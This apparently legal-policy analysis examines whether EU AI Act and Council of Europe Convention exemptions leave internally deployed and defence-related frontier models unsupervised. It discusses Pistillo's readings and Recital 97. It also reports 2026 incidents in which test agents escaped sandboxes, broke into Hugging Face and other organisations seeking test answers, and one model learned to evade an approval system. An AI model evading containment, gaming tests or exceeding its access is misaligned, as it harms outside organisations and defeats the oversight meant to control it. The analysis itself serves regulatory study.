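# Whether legal exemptions for unreleased and security-related AI leave frontier systems unsupervised

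## What do the exemptions say, and what would count as supervision?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) commonly exempt systems that are still in research, development or testing, and systems that serve military, defence or national security purposes. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains both exemptions. So does the Framework Convention on AI, a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, that opened for signature in September 2024. The exemptions matter most for the few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that build the most capable models, because these companies use new models in-house before anyone else can, and several also work for defence ministries. Whether the exemptions leave such models unsupervised depends on the exact wording and on what counts as supervision.

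### Frontier models and internal deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators identify such models in different ways. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The AI Act's category, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, carries duties to assess and reduce risk and to report serious incidents. The definitions in *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, set a relative standard, referring to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

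The Act also separates models from systems. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a model as the underlying algorithm, which end users cannot use directly, and a system as the model plus whatever people need to use it, such as an interface. For example, GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The distinction matters because some of the exemptions cover both, while one names only systems.

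Internal deployment is the use of a model or system only within the company that built it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because an internally deployed system already works and performs tasks for the company. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points out that some models are later released to the public, while others may never be.

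The usual example is GPT-4, which OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe in August 2022 and released in March 2023, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Pistillo says staff had the model for six months before the public did. OpenAI said it spent those months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration, which is close to what most people would call testing. Companies seem to use newer models for ordinary work before release. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before deploying it. An exemption for testing fits GPT-4 fairly well and Opus 4.7 much less well.

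The gap between the two kinds of access may also widen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models that can do AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public deployment. The group is small, and its answers are forecasts rather than evidence of what companies do.

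The period before release matters even if every released product is safe. Kwon and Casper note that companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, built to comply with any request, and that internal systems may be able to edit experimental code or launch training runs. Outsiders can learn about problems with a released product from user complaints, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, but they have no such signals for an internal system. An internal system may also shape its successors, since companies use current models to build the next ones. OpenAI paused internal deployment of a new model after incidents at this stage, one of which showed that a model working over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system and get around it.

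### The AI Act's three exclusions

Duties in EU product law usually begin when a product is placed on the market or put into service. Placing on the market means first making a product available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free. Putting into service means supplying an AI system for first use to a deployer (the person or body that uses it), or for the provider's own use in the EU. This second definition mentions systems but not models.

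**Article 2(3)** covers military, defence and national security in three parts. The first preserves the member states' powers over national security, whoever they entrust with the work. The second exempts AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or ...". The third exempts systems that have not been placed on the market or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there only for those purposes.

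The Act excludes only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system that an army and a police force both use does not qualify, because ordinary policing is not national security. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), concludes that a supplier serving both kinds of customer would need at least two types of system, one compliant with the Act and one outside it. The exclusion applies whatever the type of organisation, so a private contractor gets the same exclusion as a ministry, a point repeated in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law). A lab therefore cannot take its whole product range out of the Act by signing one defence contract.

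The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the exemption as covering systems "developed exclusively" for these purposes. Under the Act itself, the exemption depends on how a system is marketed, put into service or used, "with or without modification", so a system with civilian origins can still qualify once a version of it serves only an army. Article 2(3) also refers only to AI systems, whereas the two research exclusions refer to both systems and models. It therefore does not mention a general-purpose model underneath a military product.

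**Article 2(6)** excludes AI systems and models, and their output, from the Act if they were specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". The exclusion has no time limit, but it ends if the system or model acquires a second purpose. Recital 25, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that any other AI system remains subject to the Act even when it is used for research. Lawyers disagree about whether a company's in-house AI research is "scientific" in this sense.

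**Article 2(8)** excludes activity before release. The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The work need not be scientific, and Recital 25 expressly includes product-oriented research. The exclusion ends when the product goes on the market or into service. Whether a company's own use of a model also ends it is an open question, and Pistillo sets out arguments both ways.

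The exclusion in Article 2(8) has one exception, "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check conformity. For high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment and border control, the provider must draw up a testing plan and submit it to the national market surveillance authority, according to Springlex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*. The definition seems written for planned trials, and a laboratory test that reaches the outside world by accident fits it badly.

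The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A developer can therefore argue for the same result by claiming either that the activity is exempt or that the model is not yet legally a general-purpose AI model.

All of this wording dates from 2024. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not these three.

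### The Convention's three exemptions

The Framework Convention binds states, so it affects companies only through what states do. Under its text (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the Convention's principles to companies or by taking other appropriate measures. So even without an exemption, the Convention does not guarantee that a lab will have any particular duty.

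Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". A state can still choose to apply it to its intelligence services. "Related to" is looser than the AI Act's "exclusively". Unlike the AI Act, though, Article 3(2) requires these activities to be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and to respect democratic institutions and processes.

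The treaty's national security exemption is somewhat narrower than the "blanket exemption" that Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty limits the exemption to activities "if and insofar" as they relate to national security. Dual-use systems, meaning those suited to both civilian and military purposes, stay covered to the extent that their intended uses are outside national security. Regular law enforcement is also covered. But the report's opening paragraphs state that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The human rights condition also adds less than it seems to, because human rights obligations bind the states anyway.

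Article 3(3) of the Convention exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities have "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". This exemption depends on what a test could do to people, whereas the AI Act's depends on where and how the test takes place. A test on a company's own servers could therefore lose the Convention's exemption before any harm occurs, for example if it ran on real users' private messages.

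The exemption also leaves in place two other articles, one on safe innovation and one on the exchange between states of information about risks. The drafters intended that once a system becomes available for use, its design and development should also comply in principle with the Convention, including work done while the system was exempt. They did not settle who must have access before a system counts as available. Internal deployment would end the exemption if access by employees is enough, but not if the system has to be available to customers or the public.

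Article 3(4) of the Convention excludes "matters relating to national defence", with no qualifier such as "exclusively" or "insofar". The drafters took the phrase from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which places defence outside the organisation's scope. The explanatory report adds only that other international law still covers such activities. Of all the clauses in the two instruments, this one is the least qualified and gives a defence ministry's supplier the most freedom.

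### Exclusion, justification and deference

All six clauses are scope exclusions, which place an activity entirely outside a law so that none of the law's duties apply. For example, if an intelligence agency uses an AI tool solely to search intercepted messages for national security threats, the AI Act does not require the agency to explain to anyone how the tool works. A court could examine whether national security really is the only purpose, but if it is, the Act provides no further oversight.

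Under a justification clause, by contrast, the law applies, and a breach is excused only if stated conditions are met. Vogiatzoglou observes that the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, does not exclude national security from its scope. Under the Convention, the same agency would have to show that its interference with privacy has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. It might well succeed, but it would have to give reasons to a body that could reject them.

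Judicial deference is a practice of courts, and it can appear under either kind of clause. The standard of review is how closely a court examines the reasons for a decision. If a government cites security to forbid a lab from selling a model abroad and the lab sues, a deferential court asks only whether the official's explanation is plausible, while a stricter one asks for the evidence. Some treaties write deference into the text with a self-judging clause, which lets a state decide for itself whether its security requires a measure.

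The effect of a clause therefore depends partly on how strictly courts read it, and not only on whether it is labelled an exclusion or a justification. The EU's Court of Justice has long read security derogations strictly. A narrow exclusion applied by such a court may leave more activity under the law than a demanding justification clause applied by judges who accept whatever the government tells them.

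### Four tests of supervision

"Supervision" can mean anything from a published safety policy to an inspector in the building. Four questions separate the possibilities.

1. **Does a legal duty exist?** A company's own safety policy does not count, however detailed, unless a law obliges the company to have it or follow it.
2. **Must the company tell anyone outside?** A confidential report to a regulator is enough. A voluntary blog post is not.
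3. **May an outside body inspect?** This means seeing the model, the records or the premises, as opposed to reading the company's summary of them.
4. **Can an authority punish a breach?** Fines count, and so do orders to stop.

Other industries meet most of this standard before anything reaches a customer. Kwon and Casper point to US nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data, and to drug companies, which must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing.

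California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, expressly cover internal use. Developers must send the authorities confidential risk summaries and report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. On Kwon and Casper's reading, neither law provides for independent verification, so an internal model passes the first two tests and fails the third. The quality of supervision therefore depends on what companies write in their reports. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on what such disclosures should contain and proposed four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) takes a more favourable view of reporting, suggesting that regular, detailed reports may be one of the few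 ways to catch risks from internal use before they materialise.

A US federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, takes the opposite approach. It would let regulators request code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but its enforcement provisions would apply only to systems released externally. Schwab and colleagues, who mapped twenty jurisdictions including the EU in August 2026, similarly found that almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its own results.

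For a general-purpose model with systemic risk that is on the EU market, the AI Act passes all four tests. The AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces these rules, can demand information, evaluate models, request measures and impose fines. A scope exclusion removes all of these powers at once, but it affects only the AI Act. Article 2(8) requires exempt research and testing to comply with other applicable EU law, and a lab that trains an unreleased model on personal data still answers to a data protection authority.

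## Does the EU AI Act reach a model used only inside the company that built it?

The AI Act has no article on internal deployment, so whether it covers these models depends on definitions written mainly for products that leave the company. Matteo Pistillo analysed those definitions in a December 2025 memorandum, which he revised in 2026 for a legal commentary. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, summarised the memorandum in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). Pistillo argues that most internal deployment falls under the Act, but he calls the question open and doubts some steps in his own argument.

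In a hypothetical case, a US lab lets engineers in its Dublin office use an unreleased model to write training code for the next one. The engineers reach the model through an in-house coding tool, and nobody outside the company has access. Training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the level above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk.

### Why the model matters more than the tool

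Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to a provider that places an AI system on the market or puts one into service. A provider can put a system into service without supplying it to anyone else. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market.

The coding tool in Dublin is the system, and it is easier to bring under the Act than the model inside it. But covering the tool alone would achieve little, because the Act's heavier duties for systems apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment, not to writing code. The duties to assess systemic risk and report serious incidents apply to the model, as do the AI Office's powers to evaluate it and fine its provider.

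### Four routes for systems

Pistillo finds four ways in which Article 2(1)(a) to (c) could cover an internal system.

The Act's definition of putting a system into service covers supply for the provider's own use in the EU, for the system's intended purpose. Pistillo reads "supply" as making available, and he notes that the definition of an AI system does not distinguish internal systems from external ones. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, so a tool built for staff meets that condition when staff use it. On this reading, the lab put its coding tool into service when the Dublin engineers first got access. Pistillo says it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". If the model runs on servers in the United States and the engineers only log in from Ireland, a court would have to decide where the use takes place. This is still the most natural of his readings,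 because the definition mentions own use.

**Placing a system on the market.** Pistillo argues that a company can place a system on the market without selling it, since free supply counts. He takes the meaning of "commercial activity" from the Commission's guide to EU product rules, which describes it as providing goods in a business-related context, and from the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation, which includes use in a trader's own business. On this reading, the Dublin tool would be on the market because the lab uses it for business.

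Pistillo himself doubts this reading, because it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and would leave hardly any difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". He also notes that the Act refers to use "in the Union" when it defines putting into service, but to "the Union market" when it defines placing on the market. His doubts seem right, since a company that gives a tool to its own engineers has not put it on a market in any usual sense.

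**Deployers in the EU.** Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers established or located in the EU, wherever the system's developer is. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, and the definition excludes only personal, non-professional use. Pistillo gives an example close to the Dublin case, in which technical staff in the EU use an internal coding agent built overseas. The deployer would more naturally be the company than the individual engineer, who works under the company's authority. This reading fits the text well, but it makes the lab answerable as the user of a tool and not as the developer of a frontier model.

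Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output there. Suppose the lab removed its Dublin staff's access and only engineers in California used the tool. If they sent the code to Dublin and colleagues there ran it, the output would be used in the EU. Recital 12 counts "content" as output, and code presumably qualifies. Pistillo gives the similar example of a foreign lab that shares research results from an internal system with its European staff.

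All four routes require some connection to the EU, so a lab that kept both the tool and its output in the United States would fall outside them. The Dublin lab could therefore avoid the argument over whether the Act applies by cutting off its European engineers' access to the model and the code. That would be inconvenient, but the lab would not lose any European customers.

### How Recital 97 connects the system to the model

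The lab could accept that the Act covers its coding tool and still deny that it has any obligations for the model. Article 2(1)(a) does not mention putting a model into service, and the lab has not placed the model on the market.

One of Pistillo's three replies is that, in practice, a model needs an interface, permissions and computing resources to do useful work, and once a company adds these, the model is part of a system. A model that nobody has built into a system would stay outside the Act, but it would be of little use to a lab.

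His legal reply relies on Recital 97. When a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". In Dublin the steps are as follows:

1. The lab builds the unreleased model into the coding tool.
2. It puts the tool into service by giving it to staff in the EU.
3. The model then counts as placed on the market, although no customer has seen it.
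4. The duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk apply.

Pistillo's last reply is that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models, it would cover in-house systems built on narrower, weaker models but not those built on the most capable ones. He admits that this result might fit the Act's design, since other commentators describe the duties for general-purpose models as a "light" version of those for systems. The difference in treatment is also smaller than it looks, because the Act places few duties on a weak in-house system unless its use is high-risk.

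However, Recital 97 also includes an exemption. The duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Apollo Research's summary cites the recital as grounds for applying the Act to internal models but does not discuss this exemption, the part that deals most directly with internal use.

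The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of placing a model on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, these include providing access through an application programming interface (API, a connection through which other software can use the model), putting a copy on a customer's own infrastructure, and using the model for internal processes. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the internal processes must be essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or must affect the rights of people in the EU. In his memorandum, Pistillo quotes the example without this condition and treats it as support for covering internal use in general, but with the condition included, the example supports covering only the internal use that meets it.

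Some cases are easy under this test. A lab that uses an unreleased model to screen job applicants affects their rights. If the lab uses the model to answer customers' support requests, the model is probably essential to a service. If staff use it only to summarise internal meetings, the exemption probably applies.

Using the model to write training code is harder to classify. The lab can point out that its current products run without the code, that the next model is not yet a product, and that engineers could write the code themselves. The Commission can reply that the lab's business is selling models and that it cannot make them without training code. The answer would probably depend on how much the lab relies on the model. If engineers use it for occasional suggestions, it is hardly essential. If the lab could no longer finish its next model without it, the Commission has a much stronger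 case. The same model may therefore come under the Act gradually, as staff hand over more of their work to it.

The effect on people's rights is less likely to decide the Dublin case. Code that speeds up training does not normally affect anyone's rights, though code that selects and processes personal data might.

This inquiry may be unnecessary, because Recital 97 also provides that general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". That sentence comes directly after the exemption for internal processes, which suggests that the exemption was not meant for the most capable models. If so, the Act covers the Dublin model however little the lab depends on it. The lab would argue that no obligation is "relevant" until the model reaches the market, but that reading gives less effect to the word "always".

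All of this rests on Recital 97, and a recital has less legal force than an article. Pistillo cites Court of Justice rulings that a recital can help interpret a provision but cannot override it. The rule that treats a built-in model as placed on the market and the exemption for internal processes both appear only in the recital. If a court gave the recital little weight, the lab would lose its exemption but would no longer need it, because nothing would treat its internal model as placed on the market.

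The Commission's guidelines are not binding either, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a lab that relied on a narrower reading would be taking a risk.

### The research exclusions

Even if the model counts as placed on the market, the lab can argue that its research takes it out of the Act again.

Pistillo reads Article 2(6), the exclusion for scientific research, as covering only models that are both built and used solely for that purpose. A general-purpose model will rarely qualify. Recital 109 suggests that using a model for scientific research might be enough, whatever it was built for, but Pistillo rejects that suggestion because it would override the article.

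He leaves another gap open. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so a lab might build a research-only tool around a general-purpose model and claim that the tool is exempt even though the model is not. Under Recital 97, the tool is what connects the model to the Act, so if the tool is exempt, the Act may not reach the model.

The lab must also show that its research is scientific. The Act does not define the term, but Recital 25 deals separately with product-oriented research. Pistillo takes guidance from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes the two kinds of research by scale and purpose. He suggests that scientific work includes research on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to show a dangerous behaviour so that they can study it. He also includes interpretability, the effort to explain a model's internal computations. His examples of product-oriented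 work include new training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems and ways to use chips more efficiently.

Writing training code for the next commercial model counts as product development, so the Dublin lab would not qualify for the exclusion. The tool would also fall outside the exclusion if an engineer used it for both an interpretability experiment and training code, because it would no longer have a sole purpose.

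Pistillo concedes that the boundary is blurred. Scale is a poor guide to whether work is scientific, since some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous. Purpose is also uncertain, because a new learning method may begin as a theoretical result and end up as the basis of the company's next model. The requirement that science be the "sole" purpose narrows the exclusion more than any definition of science does.

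The lab has a better argument under the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 3(63), which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, makes an exception for models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The exception does not require the work to be scientific or the research to be about the model itself. Using an unreleased model to develop the next one seems to fit it almost exactly.

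There are two answers to this. One is that Recital 97 describes the excepted models as those used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so the exception would end once the lab's lawyers or recruiters also used the model. The other is that the model counts as placed on the market as soon as the coding tool goes into service, so any later use is no longer "before" its placing on the market.

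The lab can respond to this second answer that its model is not yet a general-purpose model in law, so the rule in Recital 97 about building one into a system does not apply. Each side assumes its own conclusion, and the Act does not settle which question comes first. This is probably the lab's best argument for a model used only to develop other models, but it is much weaker for a model in general use around the company.

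Article 2(8) excludes activity before release, and Pistillo distinguishes work on a model from work done with it. When engineers use the current model to write code for the next one, the exclusion can exempt the next model, which is still in development, but not the current model, which is already in use as a tool. He therefore takes the clause to cover only the time before any deployment, internal or external, which is consistent with the rest of his reading.

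Labs do not keep the two stages separate, though the distinction is clear in theory. Anthropic reported that it gave staff early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to use and evaluate before training had finished, and that use of these versions spread over time. Such staff use the model for their jobs and also help test it. Unlike Article 2(6), Article 2(8) does not require research to be the only purpose, so the Dublin lab could call its engineers' daily use a test.

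Pistillo acknowledges that it is unclear whether Article 2(8) covers planning, the main training run and later refinement, or only some of these stages. The clause also doesn't settle whether the Act covers internal use, because the exclusion ends when someone puts the system into service, and it is disputed whether internal use does that. Official guidance may reduce the uncertainty. Interoperable Europe, a Commission portal, reports that stakeholders have asked for more detail on the research exemptions, though it mentions medical research and not frontier labs.

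### Duties across a model's whole life

A separate argument is based on Article 55, which requires the provider of a model with systemic risk that the Act already covers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the model's development as well as from its release and use. The provider cannot properly assess the risks of development if it starts only on release day.

The European Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities, and risk assessment must continue throughout that life. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations. Because labs plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins, so notification may fall due before training ends.

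The voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models sets out these duties in more detail, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Pistillo points to Measure 7.1, under which signatories tell the AI Office how a model has been used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Code's definition of use covers use "by the Signatory or other actors", which includes a lab's use of its own model.

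This works well for a model that the company plans to release. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that labs' internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones. If the Dublin lab intends to sell its model in the EU after its engineers have used it in-house for about that long, its risk assessment has to cover those months and its report has to describe that use.

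It is disputed when the AI Act's duties for models begin. Recital 97 states that they apply once a model is on the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models still in development. Requiring early notification has firmer support, because Article 52 requires notice when it becomes known that a model "will" meet the threshold. The case for enforcing the other duties before release is weaker. A lab might accept that its eventual report must cover the period of internal use, but deny that the AI Office can inspect the model or order changes during that period.

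The whole-life argument is much weaker for a model that the lab never releases. Article 3(3) defines the provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops it and places it on the market. If nobody places the model on the market, it has no provider, and so nobody owes the duties. The European Commission likewise describes notification as concerning models "to be placed on the EU market". The argument extends the duties back in time from a release, and a model that stays in-house has no release unless its internal use counts as one under Recital 97.

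The Commission's broad idea of a model reduces the number of such cases. Its guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same pre-training run as one model. If a lab sells a version with safeguards and keeps one without them for its own engineers, both count as a single model that is on the market. Measure 7.1 also calls for signatories to describe the versions that are on the market or in use, including any differences in their safeguards. This covers many of the "helpful-only" versions that companies use only in-house.

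The remaining case is a model that has its own pre-training run and is never released. A lab might build a very large model, use it to train a smaller one by distillation (teaching the smaller model to imitate the larger) and sell only the smaller one. The guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell what counts as a single model. The Commission could treat the small model as a further development of the large one, which would bring both under the Act. The lab would say they are two models and that only the smaller one was ever on the market.

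### Release to chosen partners

A company may also give a model only to selected partners, which falls between internal use and public release. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so giving a single bank in Frankfurt access in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, would place the model on the EU market. This case is simpler than that of the Dublin office because the lab has supplied the model to somebody else, so the conclusion does not depend on Recital 97.

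If all the partners are American, however, the model may be in commercial use without being on the EU market. Article 2(1)(a) covers foreign providers, but only if they place the model on the market in the EU. A model under restricted release can therefore be as hard for the AI Office to reach as one that never left the lab.

For example, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 only to a limited group because of concerns about its hacking capabilities (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). In June 2026 it halted access to Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5 (Euronews, *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*, 2026), because of US export controls, which the Commission said "should not be discriminatory". Later that month the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations (Euronews,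 *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026).

European authorities had to wait longer for access. On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to the model. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the talks had lasted five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

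The talks do not show that the Act failed to cover Mythos 5. For most of that time the Commission could not yet enforce the rules for general-purpose models, because its full enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. ENISA, a cybersecurity agency, does not enforce those rules. But access came through negotiation, which is weaker than a legal right to inspect because a company that agrees to one test can refuse the next or limit what the testers see.

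Since August the AI Office has been able to demand access to models on the EU market. The EU may still have to negotiate for access to a model that only American partners use. It is also unclear whether giving a model to ENISA for testing places it on the market. Supplying a model for free can count, but a security test by a public agency is not obviously a commercial activity. A court would have good reason to rule that it is not, because otherwise a lab could take on the full set of duties just by letting a European agency examine its model, and would do better to refuse.

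## What happens when a model under test harms outsiders?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests that were meant to stay inside closed environments. The incidents were the first serious test of Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes pre-release testing from the Act's scope. They also fell under laws that apply whether or not a model has been released.

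### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and disabled some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in search of the answers to the test. OpenAI gave these dates in its technical report on the incident:

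- **8 July:** Agents (models carrying out tasks on their own) reached the public internet.
- **11 to 13 July:** They broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's live service.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected the two events and told Hugging Face.
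- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew who was behind it, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

Accounts of the discovery differ. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, instead says that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The dates partly support both versions. OpenAI's tool raised the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier. OpenAI saw the connection only after the two companies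 compared evidence, by which time nine days had passed since the break-in began.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to a cybersecurity test, and they decided it did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, told its maker about the flaw, and resumed the tests on 7 July, one day before the agents got out again. This history matters legally because a company that has already seen its agents escape will struggle to argue that the next escape was unforeseeable.

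### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six were affected, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

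State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that the earliest incidents dated from April and that two of the three organisations had not noticed them. So for about three months, neither the developer nor most of the victims knew about the incidents.

*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype, and attributes the access to a misconfigured test. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had defeated controls meant to contain them. The difference might affect how a court judges each company's care, but it has little bearing on whether the AI Act applies.

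Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### One of OpenAI's models was already on sale

Some commentary treats the Hugging Face case as involving only unreleased models. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, wrote that "unreleased models" had left the sandbox. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* makes the opposite error, describing OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model.

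The break-in involved one unreleased model and one released model. The unreleased one, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as "commercially available to external users", and its first statement called only the research model "pre-release". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, written shortly after the disclosure, describes Sol as a released product that was available in Europe. None of these sources gives a release date, so Sol was very likely, but not certainly, on the EU market when the break-in began on 11 July.

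Sol played a smaller part, but its actions alone would have been an intrusion. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others copied a small amount of data from restricted datasets.

OpenAI says it tested Sol with fewer safeguards than the commercial version has, but this makes little difference because the Commission counts all versions from one pre-training run as a single model. OpenAI describes the research model as "comparable in scale" to Sol, which leaves open whether the two share a pre-training run. If they do, the Commission could also treat the research model as a version of a product already on the market, although no customer ever used it.

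The same questions arise for Anthropic. It gave outside users access to both Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 at some point, but each model's status depends on whether Anthropic had placed it on the EU market by the test date.

### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. HSF Kramer notes that this places a duty on the model's developer, not only on the organisation that suffered the incident.

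Anselm Küsters of CEP, a European policy think tank, argued in August that the duty probably does not cover the Hugging Face incident. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, he reads Article 2(8) of the Act as excluding testing before release and Article 55(1)(c) as binding only providers whose models are on the market. He calls the gap structural because the most demanding tests of a model's abilities take place before release. He points out that in aviation, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones.

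His argument is sound for the research model if that model is legally separate from Sol. It fails for Sol if Sol was already on the market, because the test then took place after release, when OpenAI already owed the duties of a provider. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a new system of agents with special settings, which it had never sold. But Article 55 applies to models, so building a new system around Sol would not change whether Sol itself was on the market.

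Even if the model has been released, a break-in is a "serious incident" under the Act only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Access to five datasets might qualify if they held personal data about people in the EU, but probably not if they held only test questions. HSF Kramer also leaves the question open because the answer depends on the consequences. The Commission could also ask about the break-in under the voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed and which includes commitments on reporting cyber incidents.

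The Commission seems to think that the duty can cover at least some accidents in testing. Soares reports that it acknowledged OpenAI had not filed a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The legal basis for requiring that report is much clearer if the models were already on the market than if they were not.

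### Whether an internal test can place a model on the market

The Commission told MLex in September that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess incidents case by case. If such use does count, neither of Küsters's obstacles applies, because placing a model on the market ends the exclusion and makes the company a provider.

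The theory rests on Recital 97, and the research model is a poor test case for it. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the model, and they used it for research, which Article 3(63) exempts before release. The Commission would also need a connection to the EU, such as employees there with access. The theory would be much easier to apply to a coding assistant that a whole company relies on.

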